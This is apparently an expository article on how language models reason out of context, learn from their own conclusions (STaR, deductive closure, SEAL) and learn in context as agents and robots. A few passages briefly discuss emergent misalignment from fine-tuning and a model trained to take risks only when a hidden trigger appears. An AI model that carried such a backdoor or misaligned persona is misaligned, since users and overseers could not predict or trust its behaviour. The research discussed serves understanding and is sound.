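On the Bayesian account, the examples are evidence for a bad persona, and fine-tuning could supply the same evidence through the weights. Retraining a model to undo emergent misalignment also seems to change how it describes itself, according to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026).

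### Facts that models fail to combine

Other experiments have found almost no out-of-context reasoning, even on very simple problems. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on the birth years of invented people until the models could answer more than 90% of questions about the stated facts. They then asked the models about facts that followed from two of the stated ones. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, mainly for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights.

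| Inference | Guessing | After fine-tuning | Facts in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two years of birth to whether they are the same | 50.0 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| From one person's year, and the fact that another was born in the same year, to the other's year | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| From "A is older than B" and "B is older than C" to "A is older than C" | 50.0 | 52.3 | 86.5 |

Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text or training on examples of the same kind of inference made almost no difference. Training the model to write down the relevant facts before answering helped when it had to compare two years of birth, but not when it had to recall a relation, such as who was born in the same year as whom. Hu and colleagues conclude that retrieving the facts is the main difficulty.

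These failures don't necessarily contradict the successes with hidden cities. In the city experiments, thousands of distances bear on a single name, and the answer is a city the model already knows well. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the model has to look up one fact about an invented person and use it to look up another. Those tests also used only ten wordings for each kind of fact, compared with 300 for Pangolin, and models that are probably smaller than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More training might help as well. In a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, transformers trained from scratch on symbolic data first memorised facts, then learned to combine them in familiar cases, and only later did so more widely.

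Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, got better results by training very little of the model. They added new tokens to the vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents each one. They used training questions to establish, for instance, that v1 is smaller than v2 and v2 is smaller than v3, then asked the model whether v1 is smaller than v3. The results were inconclusive when the training data contained only the minimum information needed to infer the answer. With further examples, including false comparisons, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 65% over several relations, compared with the 49% expected from answering yes and no in the same proportions as the training data.

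Accuracy also rose with the distance between the two items being compared. This would make sense if training had arranged the tokens along something like a number line, where distant points are easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. The model would then have worked out most of the answer during training. If it instead reasoned step by step from v1 to v2 to v3, accuracy would be expected to fall with distance, because more steps mean more chances for error.

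Associations formed in training can also produce false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, based on experiments with five language models, that the same mechanism causes both useful generalisation and hallucination. The models associate two concepts that occur together, whether or not the two are related. For example, if everyone in a dataset who lives in France speaks French and also happens to play chess, a model may correctly infer that someone new to France speaks French, but wrongly infer that they play chess.

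### One vector added to the model's activity

A simple mechanism may be enough for these inferences. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights, on risky and safe choices, hidden cities and hidden functions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, and they got their best results when they confined the addition to one layer.

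They then recorded what this addition contributed to the model's internal activity at each token. The contribution lay along almost the same line everywhere, even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. If the model had learned a complicated procedure, the contribution should have varied a lot with the text. Instead, the training had in effect added one constant vector to the activity. To confirm this, the researchers trained a single vector from scratch without LoRA. It did as well as or better than LoRA on the out-of-context questions about risk, cities and functions.

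For the cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only where the code name appeared, so the vector acts like a new meaning for the name. If "City 12345" has much the same effect on later layers as "Tokyo", the model can answer questions about the city's country or food using what it already knew about Tokyo.

Training can find such a vector because it adds up the adjustments from many examples. If 100 examples each push the vector one unit in a shared direction and one unit in a random direction, the shared pushes add up to 100 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 10. With distances from Tokyo, making the name behave like Tokyo improves the predictions for Sydney, Paris and Lagos alike, so those examples all push the vector in that direction.

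The vector also suggests that a model could describe itself accurately without examining its own choices. A direction associated with risk could make the model both choose risky options and use words about risk when it describes itself. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that one vector reproduced nearly all of the effect of such training. They also found that the representations for different tasks were independent of one another, which counts against models having a general ability to observe themselves.

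This counts against the idea that the model recalls thousands of distances and reasons from them when someone asks about the city. But the city's name was still not in the training data. Training reduced the errors on the distances, and in doing so selected Tokyo from all the places the model could represent. The vector stores that conclusion, and the forward pass applies it. Whether the whole process counts as reasoning depends on whether the term can cover a search by gradient descent, which Evans's definition allows.

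The vector account also implies a limit, because Wang and colleagues hypothesize that training steers the model towards concepts it already represents. This fits the failure to combine facts about invented people, for whom the model has no existing concept. Emergent misalignment similarly depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning changed the activity in similar but not identical ways on training and test questions, so one constant vector is probably only part of the explanation for emergent misalignment.

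The vector account does not cover several results. GPT-3.5 learned functions such as x + 883, and it seems unlikely that the model already had a single concept for that function, though it might combine "add" with a number. Wang and colleagues did not test the coins or the odd and even sums. When they trained Gemma on the cities and functions with LoRA in every layer, the out-of-context inference almost disappeared, so even the original effect depends on how the model is fine-tuned. They also trained a model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model learned to do this with either LoRA or a single vector, but in neither case could it report that it had a trigger, whereas the models in Betley, Bao and colleagues' experiments sometimes could.

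## Can a model learn from its own conclusions?

When a model writes down a conclusion from what it has already read, it makes no new observation, so it is not obvious how it could learn anything. Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, describes this as a paradox for people as well as AI systems. In one of her examples, GPT-4 answers that 420 is not 60% of 700, then calculates 0.60 × 700 = 420 and corrects itself without being told anything in between.

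Her solution is that thinking makes existing information usable without adding any. A driver may know that today is Wednesday and that she mustn't use a certain car park on Wednesdays, and still turn into it. The two facts already imply that she should drive on, but she has to put them together before she can act on this. The form of the information matters too, since 48 is easier to recognize as an even number than XLVIII.

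There is a similar distinction in Chlon and Huang's equation. A conclusion that a model calculates from its memory can't contain more information about the answer than the memory does. But it can help the model lose less of the stored information when using it, for instance when a model that has learned a fact in one direction also writes down the reverse.

Unlike a learner with unlimited time, real learners can't draw every conclusion as soon as they have the premises, because the implications are endless and learners don't know which ones they will need. Lombrozo therefore expects them to work out many conclusions only on demand. She adds that these conclusions may be false, since even valid deduction can produce a false result if the premises are false.

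### Conclusions written into the context

Suppose a prompt states that a museum closes on the day after a public holiday, that parking there is free whenever it is closed, and that Monday is a public holiday. The user asks about parking on Tuesday, and the model writes this chain of thought:

```
1. Monday is a public holiday, so the museum is closed on Tuesday.
2. The museum is closed on Tuesday, so parking is free on Tuesday.
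```

The second step depends on the conclusion of the first, which is not in the prompt. Once the model has written that conclusion in the first line, it can read it like any other text in its context. A model that answers immediately has to do both steps in the forward pass that produces the answer.

Lombrozo cites research suggesting that written steps help most when the training data cover small clusters of related facts. A model may have read texts that place a village in a high valley and others about the climate of high valleys, but none about snow in that village. It can then combine two things it has learned:

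p(snow | village) = Σ<sub>valleys</sub> p(snow | valley) × p(valley | village)

If the village is in the high valley with probability 0.9, and the chance of snow is 0.9 there and 0.3 elsewhere, the chance of snow in the village is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Without first inferring where the village is, the model might use the average for the whole country.

Later steps build on earlier ones and can inherit their mistakes, so even a low error rate per step adds up over a long chain. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis by Ott (2025), is named for the way a model's context can deteriorate during a long generation. But a model can also correct an earlier mistake, as GPT-4 did in its answer about 420.

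For a conclusion to outlast the session, someone has to save it as text or train the model on it.

### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, and the method repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples and writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a dataset.
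2. Software compares the answers with the known correct ones and keeps only the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The software keeps this reasoning if it reaches the answer, and removes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the software has kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

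They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The table gives its percentage accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

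On the everyday questions, STaR with hints nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model about 30 times as large and fine-tuned on answers alone. The mathematics scores were low even after training. A single round with hints raised accuracy at adding two-digit numbers from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums right for numbers of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning.

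The model wrote all the new reasoning itself, but it also learned from correct answers that came from outside. Each comparison with them provided information the model might not have had.

Checking only the final answer also lets through bad reasoning. Suppose a model works out 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. With five options per question, it gets another 12% right by luck, so 23% of the reasoning that passes the check comes from lucky guesses. With two options, the share is 43%. Zelikman and colleagues found reasoning that only asserted that the question implied the answer. Sampling more varied answers made the problem worse, and on the sums the written steps eventually became meaningless.

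Some of the reasoning did improve, however. The researchers asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation above the earlier one.

STaR discards wrong answers or replaces them with reasoning based on a hint. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a later method, V-STaR, that also uses the wrong solutions, by training a separate verifier to tell them from correct ones. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each correct answer and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Developers now often train reasoning models this way.

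### Training on what follows from a fact

Fine-tuning on a fact often fails to teach a model what follows from it, as the reversal curse shows. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024), a model writes out part of that closure and then trains on it.

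The process begins with a statement called the seed. The model lists statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it, and estimates the probability that each is true. If the seed is true, everything it implies must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false. Software then picks the most probable combination of truth values consistent with this rule.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the seed "Meiji was the last Japanese emperor", 0.2 to the implication "Japan has had no emperor since 1912", and 0.9 to the contradicting statement "Akihito was emperor of Japan".

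| Seed | Implication | Contradicting statement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012 |
| False | False | True | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288 |

These are the best consistent combinations for a true and a false seed. The software therefore marks the seed as false, although the model had assigned a higher probability to its being true. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the statements marked as true. For fact-checking tasks, they also use those marked as false, as examples of claims the model should reject.

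In the experiments, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights judged whether claims were true. Its accuracy was 71.7% with a few examples in the prompt and 83.5% after training on seeds and related statements it had written. When it trained without the consistency check, its accuracy was 77.5%. The share of contradictory pairs in which the model accepted both claims also fell, from 34.4% to 19.2%.

The researchers supplied no new facts for this training, so it comes closer than STaR to learning by thinking alone. The gain is possible because the model's more reliable beliefs can correct its less reliable ones. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version, without the consistency check, helps if the model's answers to the seed questions are accurate enough and reading a correct one improves its answers to related questions enough. For example, if 80% of the seed answers are right, and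 reading a correct one raises the model's chance of answering a related question correctly from 40% to at least 50%, then at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the training answers to that question are right. That equals the original accuracy, and any correct answers that follow from wrong seeds raise the share further.

A consistent set of statements can still be false. If the model had also been wrong about Akihito, the check might have confirmed the mistake about Meiji. When the seeds come from a trusted source, the researchers treat them as true and discard only generated statements that conflict with them.

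Akyürek and colleagues also used the method to teach the model altered facts. If a country's prime minister changes, for example, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse should change too. With ten altered facts, ordinary fine-tuning answered 0.7% of such questions correctly. Training on implications, including some that combined the new fact with the model's background knowledge, raised that to 30.0%. With 1,000 altered facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%.

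In tests of the reversal curse, accuracy at naming a celebrity's child from the parent rose from 2.2% to 48.3%. Accuracy rose less for facts that link a person to a description, from 3.7% to 10.7% at naming the person from the description and from 3.0% to 15.7% at giving the description from the name. Lampinen and colleagues got near-perfect results by adding inferences to the training data, but their prompt explicitly asked for reversals. Akyürek and colleagues used a general prompt to see whether the model would produce the useful implications anyway.

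### Models that write their own training data

A model could also learn which of its conclusions are worth training on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tried this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits", which in the main experiment are lists of the passage's implications. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, then ask each copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The self-edit that leads to the best answers becomes a training example for writing self-edits.

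This requires two kinds of training, one inside the other. The inner one stores a passage in the weights, and the outer one makes the model better at preparing passages for storage. The held-out questions test whether a self-edit was useful, but not whether every statement in it was true.

The researchers used the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and passages from SQuAD, a set of encyclopaedia extracts with questions. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its context, after it had learned the passages either one at a time or 200 together.

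| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's implications, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's implications, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. After two rounds of SEAL training, the small model's own notes were about as useful as notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. But more than half of the model's answers were still wrong, even though the researchers had chosen passages it could understand when they were in its context.

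The method is also slow, because testing each self-edit means fine-tuning and evaluating a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round tested five self-edits for each of 50 passages, which would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write its own template for self-edits, instead of using the fixed one that SEAL's researchers supplied.

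### Transferring the effect of a prompt to the weights

In context distillation, a model learns to answer without a document as it would answer with the document in its context. The version with the document acts as a teacher, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of predictions:

KL(p<sub>teacher</sub>(answer | document, question) ‖ p<sub>student</sub>(answer | question))

If the teacher gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student starts at 0.3 and 0.7, training moves the student towards 0.9 and 0.1. The formula includes no check on whether the teacher is right, so if the teacher misreads the document, the student learns the misreading.

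Akyürek and colleagues compared their method with a version of context distillation. With ten altered facts, models trained by distillation answered 4.4% of the indirect questions correctly, compared with 0.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the advantage disappeared with 1,000 facts. On reversed facts, distillation did better than their method at naming a person from a description (27.0% against 10.7%) and much worse at naming a parent's child (7.1% against 48.3%). They ran distillation only as a baseline, so others might get better results with it.

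Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, transferred rules from a model's context to its weights. The task was to translate strings in five steps, each with its own phrasebook of symbol pairs. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights had the relevant rules in its context, but the loss covered only its output. During training, the researchers left out more and more of the rules, so the model increasingly had to supply them from its weights.

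Training with the phrasebooks took about a tenth as many examples as training without them. Even when the researchers left out only 20% of the rules each time, the model eventually translated perfectly without any rules. Its translations were checked against the correct ones. The method failed when the rules in the context were wrong or when the model had not first learned to use phrasebooks in context. In this case, at least, efficient in-weights learning required in-context learning.

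### Weights that change during use

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights to fit the input it has just received, usually only for that input. Its effects may last no longer than those of in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule. Rotating all the grids in a puzzle produces another puzzle with known answers, so a few demonstrations can provide many training examples. SEAL trained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights to write "self-edits", which specify the transformations and settings such as the learning rate. The model solved none of the test puzzles in context. Test-time training succeeded with 20% of its self-edits before SEAL training and 72.5% after. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits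 each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve after test-time training with the best settings.

A model can also train on ordinary text, because each prediction can be checked against the next token. *The Memory Problem*, a newsletter article from 2026, reports that researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA used this kind of training to compress a long context into a model's weights. At two million tokens, their system was 35 times as fast as one with full attention, though this doesn't show how well the model can reason from what it has stored. The article also describes Doc-to-LoRA, from the company Sakana AI, which turns a document directly into a small temporary addition to the weights.

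Some researchers want to build such updates into the architecture. *Nested Learning* describes a standard transformer as updating at two extremes, with attention responding to every new token and the layers that store long-term knowledge never changing after training. The paper's architecture, Hope, adds parts that update at rates in between and a module that learns how to change itself. Because the slower parts keep information longer, the model can partly recover what the faster ones forget. The researchers report promising results on learning new languages and answering questions about new documents.

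If the approach succeeds, in-context and in-weights learning will be harder to tell apart, because some of the weights will change as the model reads. The updates would still store false statements as readily as true ones unless something else checked the statements.

### What self-training can lose

Training on a model's own output can make later models' output less varied. Suppose a word makes up 1% of the first model's output, and each new model learns word frequencies from 100 words that the previous model generated. The chance that the word is missing from the first 100 is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can generate it.

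The general effect is called model collapse, and Ott credits Shumailov and colleagues with formalising it. In Ott's account, rare patterns disappear first, while average performance still looks normal. Over further generations, the output becomes narrower and less accurate, and in extreme cases it turns into nonsense.

Ott studied simplified cases, such as fitting a bell curve to data, generating new data from the fitted curve and fitting again. The curve's spread can shrink to nothing even if each estimate of its variance is right on average. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average factor is 1, but one generation of each kind leaves only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the variance, so the variance shrinks in a typical run.

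He proves that collapse is certain in these cases unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stay in the training set. If the original 100 words always stay in the training set, a rare word may become rarer but can't vanish. Keeping real data is therefore a good defence, although his proofs concern much simpler models than a transformer that writes text.

STaR and SEAL also differ from the loop in these proofs. STaR starts each round from the original model and the same human-made questions, and SEAL includes the original passage in its training data. Both also use correct answers from outside the model to select outputs, which adds information that the model's own text lacks. Selection can still narrow the data. Without hints, STaR trains only on problems the model can already solve, and it stops improving when the model solves no new ones.

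Self-training can also overwrite what a model learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to store one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse completely. They suggest penalising self-edits that harm earlier knowledge. Another approach is to leave the weights unchanged. *The Memory Problem* describes a 2026 method, Latent Context Compilation, that compresses a context by a factor of 16 into special tokens the model can read. It reports that this method preserved details, while two methods that update the weights damaged the model's general abilities.

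The hardest requirement to meet is a reliable way to check the model's conclusions. Arithmetic problems have known answers, but most documents don't come with questions like those in SQuAD. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. Zelikman and colleagues suggest using the majority answer from several attempts when the correct one is unknown.

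A majority vote helps only if the model is right more often than not. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority answer from five attempts is correct 68% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is correct 32% of the time, and training on those answers would reinforce the error.

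## Can AI agents learn by watching and by trying?

An AI agent acts in an environment and gets feedback, so it can check its conclusions against new observations. It can watch someone else perform a task, or try something and see whether it works. If its weights stay fixed, any improvement must come from its context or some other temporary memory.

### Copying an expert after one demonstration

At Google DeepMind, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, placed agents in simulated three-dimensional worlds containing several coloured spheres. An agent earned points for visiting the spheres in the right order and lost points for mistakes, but nothing in the world showed what the order was. In some episodes, an expert that knew the order moved through the same world. The agent could follow it, but a follower has not necessarily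 learned anything. The researchers therefore also removed the expert halfway through and checked whether the agent carried on correctly. They combined the results in one score:

CT = ½ (A<sub>full</sub> − A<sub>solo</sub>)/E + ½ (A<sub>half</sub> − A<sub>solo</sub>)/E

E is the expert's score, and the A terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 on its own. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets everything scores 20 when the expert stays throughout and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so its CT is 0.75. An agent that also remembers the order scores 20 both times, so its CT is 1.

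The researchers trained the agents by reinforcement learning alongside expert bots that sometimes disappeared. After training, the agents could learn a new order from one demonstration in an unfamiliar world and keep following it without the expert. They could also learn from a human demonstrator, although their training included no recordings of people. Their memory was an LSTM, so imitation in context, like other in-context learning, doesn't require a transformer.

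In a simple version of the task, the agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember what it had done, and eventually to find the order by testing the spheres themselves, after which they had little use for the expert. An agent learns from demonstrations only if its training includes situations where copying works better than the alternatives.

### Robots that copy a task from a recording

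Teaching a robot a new task usually means collecting many recordings of the task and fine-tuning a model on them. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) tested prompting instead. Its model, the In-Context Robot Transformer, learned to predict the next action in recordings of robot movements. People then steered a robot through a new task by remote control and put the recording in the model's context. The model then controlled a physical robot in a new environment with no further training.

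In August 2026, two companies reported similar abilities over a wider range of tasks. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second context that holds a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and the robot's latest observations. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average after one demonstration. Repeating the test in the same scenes without a demonstration would show how much the demonstration contributed to that success.

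Generalist AI did not train the model to use demonstrations. The training data were continuous recordings of activities in homes, warehouses and factories, so the model had not been trained on jumps from a demonstration to a new scene. The company suggests that the ability may come from the burstiness of physical activity, the property that Chan and colleagues had linked to in-context learning, or from the repeated cycles in physical work. It has not tested either explanation.

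The other company did train for imitation. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a model, S1, whose training data specified each task only through a demonstration, which could come from a different scene, camera angle or type of body. To predict the right actions, S1 had to work out what the demonstrator was doing and how far the task had progressed. Given a single video, it then carried out tasks absent from its training data, including potting a plant and cooking a pancake. The tasks lasted up to ten minutes.

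Skild AI compared this model with one that had the same training data and nearly the same design but received instructions in words. The table gives the average success rate per step, in per cent.

| Tasks and amount of training data | Instructions in words | One video |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, 1,000 hours | 53 | 43 |
| Unfamiliar tasks, 100,000 hours | 9 | 66 |

With little data, words worked better than video on familiar tasks, perhaps because a video contains many irrelevant details that a model can overfit to. Video was far more useful on unfamiliar tasks, partly because it shows every movement in order and so contains more information than a sentence.

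The 66% also measures success on individual steps, not whole tasks. Whenever the robot failed at a step, a person corrected the problem so that the next step could be tested. If a task had ten steps and the robot had a 66% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others, it would complete all ten without help less than 2% of the time. Both companies ran their own tests, so independent evidence would be valuable.

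Even when a robot copies a demonstration successfully, it can be unclear what the robot has learned. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, point out that the same actions can fit different goals. Someone who moves a cup from the left of a table to the right may want it on the right, or next to the plate that happens to be there. The recorded movements alone don't show which, just as three labelled words could not show whether "plim" meant animals or five-letter words. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add explicit visual reasoning to in-context imitation.

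Some of Skild AI's examples suggest that S1 learns the goal of a demonstration as well as the movements. In one video, a person watered a plant with a watering can, and the robot, which had only a cup of water, used the cup. In another, the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but the robot performed the same step with control. Skild AI selected these examples and does not say how often the robot behaves this way.

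*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) extended a robot model's context to about 8,000 time steps with test-time training, which changes some of the model's weights as the robot works. The robot could imitate a person after watching one video and improve during a task. Whether this counts as in-context learning depends on whether the changing weights are part of the model or part of its memory.

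### When demonstrations don't help

A demonstration can be redundant or even harmful. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) tested agents in interactive environments with and without video demonstrations. The videos clearly helped when the written instructions were basic. When the instructions gave detailed rules, the videos made hardly any difference for any of the four models in that comparison, presumably because they added little to the text.

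Agents without a video were also better at recognising the results of their own actions and adjusting to them. In CartPole, a simulation where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, models could manage with what they already knew about physics. Those given a video sometimes misjudged the pole's angle and lost control. In Acrobot, however, where the player swings up a two-part arm by driving only the middle joint, models without a video often misunderstood the physics, and watching a demonstration gave models useful information about how the arm responds.

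A model can also perform a familiar task instead of following the example. *Unifying Video Tasks via Spatiotemporal Analogy* (2026) describes VIGEO, a model that receives a pair of demonstration videos and a query video in one grid and generates the missing fourth video. When the query had a format familiar from training, the model could carry out the task it associated with that format instead of the one demonstrated. Similarly, language models tend to keep using labels in their usual sense when the examples in a prompt flip them.

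Timing is also a problem in long tasks. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a finding that one demonstration brings no overall gain when a language model controls a robot directly. Most methods show the whole demonstration once, at the start, but an agent may make hundreds of decisions afterwards. The paper argues that the agent needs the relevant part of the demonstration when it becomes useful.

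### A transformer that learns from other agents' learning

An expert's demonstration shows how to do a task, but not how to learn it. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on the learning histories of other agents, from their clumsy first attempts to their skilled final ones.

One of their tasks, Dark Room, takes place on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent knows its position but can't see the goal, and it gets a reward only when it reaches it. Each episode starts from the centre and lasts 20 steps. The goal stays in the same place between episodes, so an unsuccessful episode rules out up to about 20 of the 81 squares.

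The method has three stages:

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each of many tasks, such as different goal positions. The researchers save every observation, action and reward, in order and across all episodes.
2. A transformer learns to predict each action in these histories from everything that came before it within its context.
3. The researchers give the transformer a new task with its weights fixed. It chooses an action, the environment responds, and both go into its context.

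The loss in the second stage is the usual one for prediction:

L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>)

where o, a and r are the observations, actions and rewards. Early in a history the actions are nearly random, and later they are better. To predict them well, the transformer has to use the earlier rewards to estimate what the agent has learned so far and what it will do next. When the transformer acts on its own predictions, it continues the pattern of improvement, and its own results provide the information about the new task.

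The transformer improved over successive episodes on tasks that were not in its training data. It did so only when its context covered several episodes, because a single episode cannot show improvement from one episode to the next. A transformer trained only on the experts' final behaviour did not learn to search. An expert that has already learned where the goal is goes straight to it, so recordings of its behaviour contain no searching to imitate.

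The transformer also learned new tasks in fewer episodes than the algorithm that had produced its training data. This is possible because the training histories can skip episodes. If they include only every tenth episode, the transformer learns to make ten episodes' worth of progress in one. But the new tasks closely resembled the old ones, so a transformer trained in Dark Room should not be expected to learn a very different task, such as poker.

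### Language models and rewards

Language models don't normally train on complete learning histories, but they can read a list of past actions and rewards in a prompt. The simplest test of whether they learn from that list is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The player has to explore enough to find the best button and then keep choosing it.

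A player who always chooses the button with the best record so far can get stuck on the worse one. Suppose one button pays out 60% of the time and another 40%, and the player tries each once. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 probability that the better button doesn't pay out and the worse one does. The better button then has an average of zero, and the other button's average can never fall to zero, so the player never tries the better one again.

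*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 mostly failed to explore properly. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it wrote out its reasoning and received a summary of its past results calculated by other software. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), models guessed the labels of texts and were told only whether each guess was right. Keeping every past guess in the prompt worked badly, because the models did not explore enough and began to repeat themselves. They learned much better when software put a random selection of their correct guesses in the prompt.

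These models are old, but the experiments separate the ability to use evidence already in the context from the ability to choose actions that produce useful evidence. A model may be good at the first and poor at the second, and a single success rate would not show the difference.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests both abilities together. Its interactive games come without instructions, so players have to act to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The score reflects both how many games a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all the games.

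The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the test was released in March, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another one, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages what stays in its context. The foundation uses the result from its standard harness to compare the model with others. The other harness uses OpenAI's context-management features. A game can produce a long history of moves, and a model can't use a discovery from an early level if it is no longer in the context. The 37-point difference therefore shows that the ability to learn by trial depends on the whole system, not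 just the weights.

The rise since March is harder to interpret. The newer models may be better at learning from their attempts, but they may also know more about games of this type before they start, and final scores can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring what experience adds

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, designed a test to isolate the benefit of experience. (It is unrelated to CL-bench, the similarly named test of learning from documents.) It has six series of problems, 301 in all, and each series has a hidden structure that helps with later problems:

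| Task | Number of problems | What the system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Fix faults in a program | 19 | How the code is organised |
| Find free radio channels | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Estimate survival from clinical studies | 20 | Relationships that hold across studies |
| Answer questions from a database | 40 | What the obscure table and column names mean |
| Play poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
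| Forecast furniture sales | 12 | How fast demand grows for each kind of product |

Each system works through a series twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh for every problem. The normalised gain is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In the database task, a system may make up to 15 trial queries before answering, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, averaged 0.55 with experience and 0.21 without when using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its gain, the share of the distance to a perfect score that experience closed, was therefore (0.55 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about 43%. A system that learns nothing has a gain of zero, even if it scores well.

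The simplest way for an agent to keep its experience is to leave the entire history in the context. Asawa and colleagues compared this with three memory systems. In one, the model updates a notepad at every turn. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE revises a playbook after each problem. The table shows averages over the six tasks, in per cent. Reward measures performance relative to GPT-5.4 without experience, with a maximum of 100.

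| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $39 |
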